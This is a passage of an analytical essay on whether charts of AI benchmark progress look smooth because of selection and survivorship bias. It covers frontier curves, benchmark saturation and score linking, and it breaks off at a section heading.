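# Selection and survivorship bias in reading machine learning history as smooth progress

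## The claim of smooth progress and the objection from selection

People who study the history of machine learning often plot some measure of performance against time, and the line usually rises steadily. Some forecasters extend that line into the future. Others raise the objection from selection. They suspect that much of the line's steadiness comes from which tests people kept using, which quantities they chose to plot, and which research approaches they stopped mentioning.

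Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, claimed in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that AI has progressed smoothly. He wrote that public opinion swings between despair and excitement every few months, while underneath there has been "a smooth, unyielding increase in AI's cognitive capabilities".

The claim is surprising because the source of the improvement kept changing. A period's driver is its main source of improvement, and a driver switch is a change from one driver to another. In the early decades of AI, the driver was rules that programmers wrote by hand. Then came statistical learning, in which a program estimates its rules from examples, followed by deep neural networks, which pass data through many layers of adjustable connections, and then larger training runs. Since 2024, much of the gain has come from reinforcement learning for reasoning, in which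 a model practises on problems and training strengthens the working that led to right answers. Switches don't have clear boundaries. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), a report from a research group that tracks the field, splits models into "reasoning" and "non-reasoning" but notes that several things changed within the same few months, including how much computation models spend on each answer.

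Progress is usually measured with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks and a rule for scoring the answers. Most charts in this debate show a frontier series, the best result known at each date, whoever achieved it and by whatever method. Once the leading systems all score close to the maximum, a benchmark no longer separates them. This is called saturation, and it leads researchers to move to a harder benchmark. A chart that covers many years therefore has to put scores from different benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI's report names the shortage of benchmarks that span a long range of models as the main limit on its analysis.

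### What would count as smooth

A line that looks smooth to one person can look kinked to another, so the word needs a test. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, written for a project that searched the history of technology for sudden jumps, offers a usable one. Take the rate of progress up to the last point before the event. See how much the new point adds, convert that into years at the old rate, and subtract the years that really went by:

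jump in years = (new value − last value) ÷ earlier yearly rate − years elapsed

In AI Impacts' example, a technology stands at 600 units and has been gaining two units a year. Five years later, a new development takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken a hundred years at the earlier rate but took five, so the jump is 95 years. For a quantity that grows exponentially, the same calculation uses doublings. If something doubles every year and then rises eightfold in one year, it has doubled three times, making three years' progress in one, so the jump is two years.

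The size of a jump in progress depends on the curve one fits to earlier data. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) includes the SS *Great Eastern*, an unusually large Victorian steamship. The ship was a jump of around 400 years of progress against an exponential trend in ship size, but 11 or 13 years against a hyperbolic trend, which steepens faster than an exponential.

The choice of threshold also matters. AI Impacts reports only jumps equal to more than ten years of progress, and two famous episodes in AI count as smooth by that standard. AlexNet, the neural network whose success in a 2012 image-recognition contest helped make deep learning the field's main driver of progress, did not produce a ten-year jump in error rates, and no chess program between 1984 and 2018 produced one in playing strength. But ten years is a lenient threshold for a field whose drivers have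 lately lasted only a few years each, because a switch from one driver to the next could deliver nine years of progress overnight and still count as smooth. The AlexNet comparison also rests on only two years of earlier contest results.

Even after the curve and the bar are settled, "smooth" can mean three different things. A series is smooth in level if it does not jump at the switch. It is constant in slope if it keeps rising at the same rate afterwards. It is predictable if someone who had only the earlier data, and had already chosen what to plot, could have forecast the later values. A break is a jump in the level of a series or a lasting change in its slope.

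Checking only for jumps can miss a sharp change in the rate of progress. In AI Impacts' data, land speed records show no jump equal to ten years of progress when measured against a single straight line through all the records. Yet at about the time the first jet-propelled car appeared, the rate of increase went from 1.8 miles per hour a year to 164.

The switch to reasoning models is a good example because Epoch AI publishes the data. Its Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score, and Epoch AI fits one straight line to the record-setting models without reasoning training and another to the record-setting reasoning models. On 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, the two lines were about 4.7 points apart. The line for models without reasoning training rises by roughly 6 points a year, so the gap equals about nine months of progress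 at that rate.

But that older line includes models released after September 2024, which no forecaster could have used then. Among earlier models, the record rose from 126.2 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 130.0 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, or 3 points a year. At that rate, o1-mini's score of 136.6 came about two years early. Both the nine-month and two-year estimates are uncertain, since the 90% interval on GPT-4's score alone is more than nine points wide. Even so, a jump in that range would be modest by AI Impacts' standards but considerable for an industry that releases new models every few months.

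The index did not rise at a constant rate. Its frontier rose by 6 points a year before the switch and by 14 points a year after it. The earlier trend also predicted later scores poorly. Extended to June 2026, it reaches about 144, but Claude Fable 5, released that month, scored 162.5. That gap equals nearly three years of progress at the old rate, and it opened in less than two years. It is less clear whether the rate changed abruptly or gradually. In Epoch AI's April report, a pair of separate lines gave the best forecasts overall on three of the four measures, but several steadily steepening curves also did well. An earlier Epoch AI analysis dated the acceleration to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model came out.

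The same switch to reasoning models can change the trend in one series and not in another. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, and Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's figures for it in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly equal losses but capability scores of 127 and 149. The switch to reasoning is therefore barely visible on a chart of loss, where the trend changes at a different date. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two joined lines to OpenAI's series and found that the logarithm of perplexity, a standard form of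 the loss, fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since. An analyst who stopped at the end of 2025 could have used accurate data to show either steady or accelerating progress, depending on the series chosen.

### Selection bias and survivorship bias

Selection bias is error that arises because the cases someone observed differ systematically from the cases they want to learn about. Survivorship bias is the kind in which failed cases are missing because they failed. A historian who plots a quantity because it makes a straight line introduces selection bias but not survivorship bias, since the other quantities could be left out without anything having failed.

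The textbook case of survivorship bias comes from mutual funds, which pool investors' money. Averaging the past returns of all the funds on sale today overstates how well fund managers do, because funds that disappear tend to do so after performing poorly, as Elton, Gruber and Blake (1995) explain in *Survivorship Bias and Mutual Fund Performance*. To avoid this bias, they listed every fund that existed at the end of 1976 and followed each one forward. When a fund merged into another, they accounted for the merger terms when calculating its return.

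Mutual funds show how much difference survivorship bias can make. *Why Worry About Survivorship Bias?*, by the fund company Dimensional, covers actively managed US share funds from 1991 to 2020 and compares their alpha, the return beyond what a fund's exposure to the market would explain. The median was −0.84% a year among surviving funds and −1.44% among all funds, including defunct ones. The bias can also grow with the length of the record. *Mutual Fund Survivorship* (2002) puts it at 0.07% a year in one-year samples and at 1% in samples longer than fifteen years, because a fund's survival seems to depend on several years' results and not just the last year's.

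Missing failures can distort patterns as well as averages, and the distortion of patterns is closer to the problem with progress charts. Suppose no fund manager has any skill, but some funds take bigger risks than others. Risky funds whose bets go wrong close and drop out of the data. The risky funds that remain tend to show high returns both early and late, so past winners seem to keep winning. *Survivorship Bias in Performance Studies* (Brown et al., 1992) showed with numerical examples that this effect can be strong enough to account for the then-recent evidence that past fund performance predicts future performance.

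### The argument and three ways to object

The argument from smooth progress to a forecast runs as follows:

1. The frontier series kept to one trend across several driver switches.
2. The record is a fair sample of what happened.
3. So driver switches do not disrupt trends.
4. So today's trend will probably survive the next driver switch.

Defenders of the smooth-progress claim often support it with a model of overlapping S-curves. Each driver of progress improves quickly and then levels off, but by then another has begun to climb, so the total keeps rising. Sceptics reply that the model doesn't determine how long the flat stretches between drivers should last.

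On Epoch AI's index, the switch to reasoning models more than doubled the slope, so the "one trend" in Step 1 is false there if it means a constant rate. A defender can instead make the weaker claim that switches do not slow progress, which fits the capability data since 2024. This claim still supports a forecast of continued progress, but not of any particular rate.

The selection objection is about step 2. Someone who raises it can accept that every point on the chart is correct and that the line through the points is straight, but still deny that the chart represents the whole history. A record is a fair sample here if its series are, on the whole, no smoother than those someone could have drawn from everything that happened. It may fall short because researchers drop a benchmark when scores on it stop moving, because analysts settle on a measure after seeing that it gives a tidy line,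 or because stalled research disappears from the comparison, much as a closed fund disappears from the listings. If step 2 fails, step 3 loses its support, though it might still be true.

People who raise this objection mean different things by it, and the differences affect what a forecaster should do next.

The mildest version of the objection is only that the evidence is weaker than it looks. If chart-makers tend to discard series with kinks, then a field that moved steadily and a field that moved in jumps will leave behind similar charts, so a smooth chart does little to show which kind of field produced it. This doesn't establish whether progress was actually smooth. A forecaster who accepts the objection returns most of the way to what they believed before seeing the chart. The objector only has to show that this selection exists and is strong.

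A bolder version of the objection is that real progress was jumpy and the record conceals it. Eliezer Yudkowsky leans this way in a dispute with Paul Christiano over how abruptly advanced AI will arrive. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he argues that progress may look gradual only in retrospect, to people who know which metric to graph. If so, a forecaster should expect a jolt at the next switch. But showing that the record is selective does not establish that the jumps happened. Elton and colleagues could measure how much the surviving funds inflated average returns because they recovered the returns of the funds that had vanished. Somebody would have to recover the record of abandoned benchmarks and stalled methods in the same way, and find jumps in it, to support the bolder claim.

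According to the remaining version, selection sometimes does the opposite, creating false breaks and hiding real smoothness. Finance research gives some reason to take this seriously. Brown and colleagues showed that survivorship can make performance look more persistent than it is, whereas *Mutual Fund Survivorship* found that in US data, restricting the sample to survivors weakened the evidence of persistence. The direction of the bias depends on the rule by which cases drop out.

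Collections of historical jumps are also affected by selection. AI Impacts found a jump of more than ten years' progress in 20 of the 38 trends it examined, but its researchers had looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, and they describe their figures as a loose upper bound on how common jumps are. Epoch AI's evidence of acceleration has a milder selection problem. The three measures that sped up draw heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically and where the laboratories had concentrated their reinforcement learning. A single straight line best fitted the fourth measure, an index built from an unusual set of coding tasks with tight resource limits, but Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data for it and could easily have missed a break.

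A frontier series can also mislead when the company leading it changes. In a late 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2024) separated the index by company and found that the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI's models. The slope for Anthropic's models didn't change in the same way until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled. Many people read that as a new acceleration caused by coding agents helping to build AI. nostalgebraist notes that if the frontier had sped up twice, it would now be moving at four times its original pace. But each company had doubled its pace only once, and the later doubling may just reflect Anthropic adopting reinforcement learning for reasoning a year after OpenAI. This explanation is tentative because, as nostalgebraist acknowledges, the data for any single company are sparse and noisy.

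## Why a best-so-far curve hides methods that stall

The combined frontier chart hid the pattern that nostalgebraist found by looking at each company separately, and a frontier series can hide stalled research methods in the same way. Once another method does better, the stalled one no longer affects the line, even if nobody meant to hide it.

### The running maximum

Write x_i(s) for the score of method i at date s. The frontier at date t is then

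M(t) = max over all methods i and all dates s ≤ t of x_i(s)

A best-so-far curve is a running maximum. It can never fall, because every result that counts at one date also counts at all later dates, and adding results to a set cannot lower its maximum. Suppose a method never scores above c. Once another method does, the curve stays above c for good, and the stalled method no longer affects it.

If all research in a field stopped, its best-so-far curve would go flat rather than fall. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, collected scores for 39 language models released between 2019 and 2025 and plotted the running maximum on each of five benchmarks, which he calls the frontier envelope. He reports that frontier performance rose "monotonically" on every major benchmark, meaning that it never went down, but this is true of any running maximum.

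The steepness and shape of the rise are still informative. On GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific knowledge, a curve that levels off at 92% fits Krakauer's frontier much better than a straight line, while a straight line fits better on the mathematics benchmark MATH. But he had only seven to ten frontier points for each benchmark, and on the programming test HumanEval his best-fitting curve levels off at 104%, which is above the maximum possible score.

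Krakauer also found a change that does not show up in the frontier. For models from March 2023 to March 2024, the average correlation between scores on four benchmarks was 0.90, so a model that did well on one test nearly always did well on the others. For models from September 2024 onwards, when reasoning models arrived, it was 0.43. The later group contains only four models, too few to confirm the change statistically. If the change is real, the switch to reasoning altered what leading models were good at while the best score on each test kept rising.

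### When a staircase looks like a slope

Suppose a field has three methods, A, B and C. Each one follows an S-curve, improving slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears a ceiling:

score at year t = ceiling ÷ (1 + e^(−(t − midpoint) ÷ width))

The ceilings are 10, 20 and 30, and the midpoints, where each method reaches half its ceiling, are at years 10, 20 and 30. A method takes about 4.4 widths to climb from 10% to 90% of its ceiling. The table gives the frontier for two widths, and for the narrower width with method C removed.

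| Year | Width 2 | Width 4 | Width 2, without C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 15 | 9.2 | 7.8 | 9.2 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 25 | 18.5 | 15.5 | 18.5 |
| 30 | 19.9 | 18.5 | 19.9 |
| 35 | 27.7 | 23.3 | 20.0 |

With a width of 2 years, the frontier looks like a staircase. It gains 0.8 points between years 15 and 20, 8.5 over the next five years, and 1.4 over the five after that. Each method takes about nine years to make most of its climb and a new one appears every ten, so each has almost finished before its successor takes over. With a width of 4 years, the climbs last nearly eighteen years and overlap. The five-year gains vary only between about 2 and 5.5 points, and the line looks much straighter.

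Neither line can decline, because each plots a maximum, but whether they are smooth depends on successors having already improved a lot by the time the leading method slows down.

Without C, the frontier levels off just below 20. If C arrives ten years late, the frontier gains only about one point between years 26 and 41. Yet with a width of 2, all of these charts are identical until year 31, when C would overtake B on the original schedule. A forecaster in year 30 who sees only the frontier can't tell whether C is about to take over, is a decade away or doesn't exist.

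### Luck adds to the maximum

The scores so far have been exact, but real benchmark scores include some luck, so picking the best of many adds an upward bias.

Suppose every model in a field has a true score of 70, and each test result is off by a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. That is about the sampling error on a test of 500 questions. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, a single result averages 70, the best of 10 averages 73.1, the best of 100 averages 75.0 and the best of 1,000 averages 76.5. If the number of models tested grows tenfold in each period, the best-so-far curve rises by an average of 3.1 points, then 1.9, then 1.5, even though no model has improved.

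A constant bias of 3 points would raise the whole curve without changing its slope. Changes in the number of models or the amount of noise distort the slope, and the number of models has grown a great deal. Luck can also hide real progress. Once luck has pushed the record to 73.1, a new model with a true score of 72 will beat it only about three times in ten, so a real two-point improvement may look like a stall.

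This bias is probably modest in practice. Models tested on the same questions share some of their luck, because some sets of questions are easier for all of them, and this reduces the bias. It is also small compared with the tens of points that leading models have gained on the major benchmarks. It matters most to someone interpreting the last two or three points on a chart. Retesting the record holder on fresh questions removes the bias, since in this example the second score would average 70.

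### Envelope curves

Forecasters were joining successive S-curves into one long trend well before AI benchmarks existed. Hetman (1977) describes the technique in *Methods of Technological Forecasting*, a survey written for NATO's aerospace research group. The forecaster draws an S-curve for each technology that has performed a given function, such as moving people quickly, and then draws a line, called the envelope curve, that touches all of them from above. Forecasters liked that the envelope didn't predict a slowdown merely because the current technology was close to its limit. In many published examples, the envelope was a straight line on a logarithmic scale, which means exponential growth.

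As Hetman makes clear, the method assumes that a newer system takes over before the older one has used up its possibilities. The same overlap straightens the frontier in the example above. Someone who extends an envelope into the future has therefore assumed a timely successor, and can't cite the extended line as evidence that one will arrive.

Hetman also expected the envelope to level off eventually. He noticed that writers on the subject had been repeating the same examples for a decade, and doubted that the technique had made much progress. This repetition is a selection problem too, because favourite examples reveal little about how often successors fail to appear. One chart he reproduces shows top speeds on an axis from 1750 to 2000, rising from trains and cars through aircraft and chemical rockets. The chart includes interstellar spacecraft and nuclear rockets, though no nuclear rocket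 had flown by 2000.

The economist Robert Ayres defended envelope curves but also gave a detailed account of why progress is uneven. *The Industry-Technology Life Cycle* (Ayres, 1987) describes a cycle in which a breakthrough opens up a new area, research there is productive at first, and then it yields less and less until the technology reaches a barrier. Ayres thought the timing of barriers and breakthroughs was very hard to predict. Some economic models assumed that the chance of an innovation depended almost entirely on research spending. If those models were right, he wrote, progress would be "much smoother than it actually is".

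Steel is his clearest case. Smelting iron ore takes about 1,100°C, but making steel in bulk takes about 1,540°C. Another 50 degrees made little difference when the best furnaces reached 1,300°C, but it made mass-produced steel possible once they reached 1,500°C. A chart of furnace temperatures could have risen quite steadily while the usefulness of furnaces jumped.

In *Turning point*, Ayres (2006) later argued that exponential economic growth until 2100 can't be taken for granted. He said the strongest argument for continued growth was one he had made himself, that economies have inertia and tend to carry on as before, and he cited his defence of envelope curves in support. One reason for his doubt was that US gains in the efficiency of turning fuel into useful work had been greatest before 1970, and he saw no replacement for this source of growth. He warned that US growth could soon stop,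 but the economy has grown in most years since. He may have been right that one driver was fading and still wrong about total growth, a common risk for forecasters who reason from the drivers they can identify.

### Kurzweil's paradigms

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the best-known version of the argument, about computers. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he uses "paradigm" to mean a method of solving a problem, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip to make computers more powerful. He argues that each paradigm brings exponential growth until it runs out of potential, and then a new one allows the growth to continue.

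As evidence, he plotted calculations per second per $1,000 for 49 "famous" calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. They cover five paradigms: mechanical devices, electrical relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. By his figures, speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. His series never stalls for long, but its slope changes, and he believed that growth itself was speeding up.

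Choosing machines by fame can bias the sample, because a machine often becomes famous for outdoing earlier ones. A list of famous machines is therefore roughly a running maximum. It is likely to omit computers that were no better value than their predecessors and designs that later machines didn't build on. The overall rise in computing power is far too large for this bias to explain, but the bias could easily make the changeovers look cleaner than they were.

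Kurzweil also claimed more than the chart supports. In remarks printed in *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), he said that "at least twenty" paradigms were waiting to replace Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. He said nobody could be sure which would win, but that "invariably" one of them suits the task of keeping growth going. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he treats the trend as proof that the Singularity, a point at which technological change becomes overwhelmingly fast, is inevitable. But five paradigms provide only four changeovers, too few to show that a suitable replacement always appears.

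Kurzweil and his critics agreed that Moore's Law would end but disagreed about what would follow. *Singularity draft review* (2005), a discussion of his work on the blog Crooked Timber, points out that no exponential trend can continue forever. On the trend of the time, transistors would be smaller than atoms within fifteen years. Kurzweil expected Moore's Law to end by 2019, but he argued that something would replace transistors, just as transistors had replaced vacuum tubes. His main evidence for the next success was therefore past successes. Sceptics can easily underestimate progress, too. The review reports that the industry's plans covered only two or three more generations of chips, enough for perhaps a hundredfold increase in computing power, and the industry has since gone well beyond that.

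A line across all five paradigms also requires a quantity that applies to both an 1890 census machine and a microchip. Transistor counts would not work, so Kurzweil used speed per dollar. Tuomi (2003) complains in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* that people had stretched Moore's original claim about chip manufacturing to cover processor performance, the economics of computing and even social development, often far beyond its assumptions.

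### Do technologies follow S-curves at all?

Both Ayres and Kurzweil built the long trend out of S-curves. Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis, who study marketing, checked whether real technologies have that shape. They examined performance data for 23 technologies in *The S-Curve of Technological Evolution* (2004) and reported on 14 technologies from four markets in a journal article, *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation* (2005). Performance seemed to move in steps, with long periods of no improvement followed by sharp gains. Their data contradicted the single S-curve of the standard view, in which a new technology starts out worse than the old one, overtakes it once and ends up better.

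*The Myth of S-Curves*, an article in the magazine Effective Executive, similarly warns that most technologies show no S-shape and that several show more than one, growing again after a slow or flat period. Early neural networks did something like this, stalling and later returning as deep learning. A method can leave the frontier and come back, so a flat stretch is weak evidence that it is finished.

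Fourteen technologies from four markets are a small sample, and AI methods may behave differently. If the result carries over to AI, it removes the usual explanation for smooth envelopes, but smooth envelopes are still possible. A frontier made of technologies that improve in steps can rise steadily if there are many of them and their steps come at different times. A steady rise is more likely in a field with a dozen active approaches than in a field with two, whatever the shape of each approach's curve.

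S-curves are common in the spread of new products, and people sometimes cite this to defend them, but adoption differs from performance. The share of households with a refrigerator can't pass 100%, so its growth has to level off, whereas a technology's performance may have no ceiling nearby. Even for adoption, S-curves are hard to use. Ayres noted in 1987 that the spread of innovations often lacks the symmetry that the simplest S-curve requires. In *A brief exploration of S-curves*, a thesis on energy forecasting, Wagenvoort (2026) identifies biases in the standard ways of estimating the curves. Wagenvoort also observes that energy forecasts have systematically underestimated the technologies that matter most for replacing fossil fuels, so forecasters can see a ceiling too early as well as too late.

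### When the frontier is the right thing to plot

A frontier chart still suits someone who cares only about the best system. A company deciding what AI will be able to do for it next year doesn't need an average that includes abandoned methods. The comparison with mutual funds doesn't apply here, because investors in a failed fund lost money, while a user of AI can switch to whichever method is ahead, and that method is no worse because others failed.

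We might also expect successors to arrive at about the right time, because researchers and money move to other methods when one stalls. Ayres reports the management consultant Richard Foster's finding that the same research effort often improves a younger technology 5 to 20 times as much as an established rival near its limits. Foster's example was the cord that reinforces tyres. The first $60 million of research on rayon cord improved performance by 800%, the next $15 million by 25% and the last $25 million by 5%. By then nylon was better than rayon, and polyester was improving quickly. If this is typical, successors arrive when they do because a stall makes them worth developing.

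Reasoning about barriers can also make people too pessimistic. In 1987 Ayres listed chess among the problems that computer scientists had underestimated. He wrote that progress had slowed and that nobody still predicted when computers would catch up with the best players. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997.

But effort doesn't always produce a successor. Ayres also describes the refining processes that turn heavy oil into petrol. New processes in 1922, 1936 and 1942 improved performance by about 22%, 35% and 25% over the ones before. The original 1913 process cost $92,000 to develop, and the 1942 process cost $15 million. A chart that ended in 1942 would have shown three successors in twenty years, each substantially better than the last. Performance then stopped improving, although refiners made the process cheaper to run. Nuclear fusion is a more extreme case. Physicists expected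 controlled fusion to be not much harder than fission, but then discovered instabilities in the hot gas they were trying to contain. By 1987, the expected date of a working power plant was getting later every year.

The bias arises when people infer from the frontier that a successor will always arrive in time. The curve shows which successors took over, but not how many candidates failed, how close the field came to running out of them, or whether any remain now, so estimating the chance of a timely successor requires other evidence.

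Some of that evidence lies below the frontier, in methods that are not yet the best. In the example with a width of 2 years, the frontier rises only from 18.5 to 19.6 between years 25 and 28, which looks like the start of a plateau. Over the same three years, C climbs from 2.3 to 8.1. A forecaster who plots each method separately can see C rising, and would have reason to worry if no method were rising like this below the frontier. But C's early scores don't show where it will level off, because a method that will stop at 10 can look much the same at first.

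## Replacing saturated benchmarks and joining old scores to new

Benchmarks, like methods, drop out of the record. The shape of a chart covering many years depends on which tests researchers kept and how the chart-maker joined one to the next.

### Which benchmarks last

*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott et al., 2022) traced 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing. A large share quickly approached saturation, and many others were never widely used. Scores on individual tasks also tended to rise in unforeseen bursts, although charts covering long periods suggest smooth progress.

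Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied more recent tests in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. They found 190 benchmarks in 61 reports by major AI developers. They kept those that appeared in at least five reports and added others that researchers cited often or that filled gaps in the sample. Of the final 60 benchmarks, all text-only, 29 showed high or very high saturation.

Their index compares the best score on a benchmark, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅:

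R = (s₁ − s₅) ÷ SE

SE = √( (s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) ÷ √n )

index = e^(−R²)

Here n is the number of questions, and SE estimates how much the gap between two scores could vary by chance. When the gap is small compared with SE, the index is close to 1. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high when the index is at least 0.7 and very high when it is at least 0.9.

The usual formula for SE divides by n, but Akhtar and colleagues divide by the square root of n so that a few enormous benchmarks don't dominate the results. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, the best system scores 93% and the fifth best scores 91%. Their formula gives an index of 0.92, which is very high saturation, while the usual formula gives 0.07, which is low. When they tried the usual formula, the ranking of benchmarks hardly changed, but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band, out of five. Since the usual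 formula can only lower the index, the count of 29 is toward the high end.

The index also doesn't distinguish saturation from stagnation, although the paper's definitions do. In both states, nobody can reliably tell the top systems apart. Saturation also requires scores near the ceiling, but the formula uses the best score so far as the ceiling. If the top two scores in the example were 30% and 28%, the index would be 0.97, higher than with the original scores. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that the index can be high when scores are low. Progress on some of the 29 benchmarks may therefore have only stopped for now.

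Scores can also plateau at a low level because the test is faulty. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that, on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, many of the tasks that systems often failed had checks that rejected correct solutions.

By this measure, 43% of the benchmarks released in the previous two years were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old. With so few benchmarks, that difference could be due to chance.

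Epoch AI says benchmarks typically saturate in one to three years. If every benchmark lasted that long, a ten-year chart would need four to ten of them end to end.

### Dropping finished tests and dropping stuck ones

Suppose a research group follows ten benchmarks. Over a year, scores rise by 10 points on six and don't move on the other four, so the average rise is 6 points. If the group drops the four flat benchmarks, the average rise becomes 10 points.

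Whether 10 is a better figure than 6 depends on why scores on the four benchmarks were flat. If they had already reached 97%, they had almost no room to rise, and the average of 6 was too low. If they were stuck at 30%, AI had not improved at four kinds of task, and dropping those benchmarks introduces survivorship bias, which makes progress look broader and faster than it was.

Dropping stagnant benchmarks can hide jumps in performance as well as stalls. Akhtar and colleagues point out that a stagnant benchmark may start to distinguish between systems again after a change such as the arrival of reasoning models. If researchers stopped using it while scores were flat, nobody records the jump.

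Retiring saturated benchmarks also biases the record through the choice of replacement. Designers want a test that today's systems mostly fail but next year's might pass, because a test on which every system scores zero can't rank them. The record therefore consists mainly of tests that were about to become easier for AI. Even a field that was stuck on some problems and advancing on others would show one rise in scores after another, because new tests would tend to come from the areas that were advancing.

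It is hard to say how often stagnant benchmarks disappear. Akhtar and colleagues required up-to-date leaderboards, so their sample leaves out abandoned tests. Epoch AI's collection, which supplies the data for much of this debate, is weighted towards benchmarks that are widely used and not yet saturated. Measuring the bias would require listing every benchmark published in a given year and running today's systems on all of them. Elton and colleagues took a similar approach to mutual funds.

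### How linking works

Even with a fair selection of tests, a chart-maker has to put their scores on one scale. A score of 50% on school arithmetic and 50% on research mathematics are obviously different achievements. Linking solves this by using systems that took both tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, use this formula:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the system's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, both in the same units. The slope α is the benchmark's discrimination, or how sharply its score rises with capability. The function σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A system whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Systems far above that point all score close to 100% and systems far below it all score close to zero, so the benchmark can't distinguish between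 systems within either group.

The formula is easier to use after converting scores into log-odds, which straightens the curve:

ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) = α(C − D)

A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, 73% has 1, 88% has 2, and 12% has −2. Each extra unit of capability adds α to the log-odds.

For example, if an old test has a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1, system P, which scores 73% on it, has a capability of 1, and system Q, which scores 88%, has a capability of 2. On a new test, P scores 12% and Q scores 50%. Q's capability is one unit higher than P's, and its log-odds on the new test are two higher, so the new test has a discrimination of 2. Since Q scores 50%, the new test's difficulty equals Q's capability, which is 2.

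System R takes only the new test and scores 88%. That score has log-odds of 2, which puts R one unit of capability above the test's difficulty, so R has a capability of 3. We can estimate that R would score about 95% on the old test without running it.

Linking the two tests this way required two shared systems. With only Q, an analyst could have aligned the tests at one point but would have had to guess the new test's discrimination. Assuming it matched the old test's would have put R at 4 and doubled R's lead over Q.

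### What the data cannot fix

Test data can't determine where the scale starts or how large a unit is. Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty leaves their differences, and so every predicted score, unchanged. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every discrimination also leaves the predicted scores unchanged. Ho and colleagues fix the scale by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1. Like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit, these choices can't turn a straight trend into a curved one.

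A more serious problem is that the scores alone don't determine the shape of the curve. Stretching the upper half of the capability scale to twice its length, and redrawing each benchmark's curve to match, leaves every predicted score the same but makes a steady rise look like an acceleration. The linking model rules out such stretching by requiring every benchmark to follow the same S-curve, which may only shift sideways or become steeper or shallower.

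Gregory Lewis criticizes this requirement in an essay of 4 August 2026, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*. He sees little reason why, on every benchmark, going from 22% to 37% should represent the same gain in capability as going from 88% to 95%. Without that assumption, he argues, the scores show which systems are better but not by how much. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fit the data as well as the S-curve did, so the data provide little support for choosing the S-curve. But Lewis concedes that swapping one standard curve for another would mostly change fine detail and not the broad trend.

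### How a join can hide a slowdown

Discrimination can cause more distortion. Suppose AI capability grows by 0.5 units a year for four years and then slows to 0.25. In year 4, researchers retire the old test, which has a discrimination of 1, and adopt a new one with a difficulty of 3 and a discrimination of 2. That year's leading system scores 88% on the old test and 12% on the new one.

A chart-maker who doesn't know about the difference in discrimination converts both sets of scores to log-odds and shifts the new set upward until it meets the old one in year 4. The table shows the result, along with a second case in which capability growth never slows.

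| Year | Test | Capability, with slowdown | Score | Joined line | Capability, steady growth | Score | Joined line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Old | 0 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 2 | Old | 1 | 73% | 1 | 1 | 73% | 1 |
| 4 | Old | 2 | 88% | 2 | 2 | 88% | 2 |
| 6 | New | 2.5 | 27% | 3 | 3 | 50% | 4 |
| 8 | New | 3 | 50% | 4 | 4 | 88% | 6 |

In the first case, the growth of capability halves, but the same gain raises the score twice as much on the new test, so the joined line keeps rising by 0.5 a year and hides the slowdown. In the second case, capability grows steadily, but the joined line's slope doubles from 0.5 to 1 only because the test changed.

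Running older systems on the new test corrects this. The leading system from year 2 would score about 2% on it, which is −4 in log-odds, compared with −2 for the leader from year 4. Those two systems were only one unit apart on the old test, so the new test has twice the discrimination. Halving the gains on the new test recovers the true growth of 0.25 units a year.

The accuracy of the correction depends on how precise the overlapping scores are. If the new test has 100 questions, the year-2 system would get about two right. If by chance it got three right, the estimated discrimination would fall to 1.5, and the estimated growth after year 4 would be 0.34 units a year. If it got one right, those estimates would be 2.6 and 0.19. Estimated growth slows in both cases, but the size of the slowdown is quite uncertain.

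More overlap reduces this error, but the analyst must still assume that the new test's discrimination, measured on older systems, is the same for later ones. That is reasonable if there is one underlying ability and later systems simply have more of it. The assumption may not hold if later systems are of a different kind and unusually good at the tasks in the new test.

Schools have a similar problem when they link the tests that children take in successive years. According to Lewis, children's progress can appear to speed up or slow down as they get older, depending on the linking method, and there is little evidence to show which method is right.

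### The Epoch Capabilities Index

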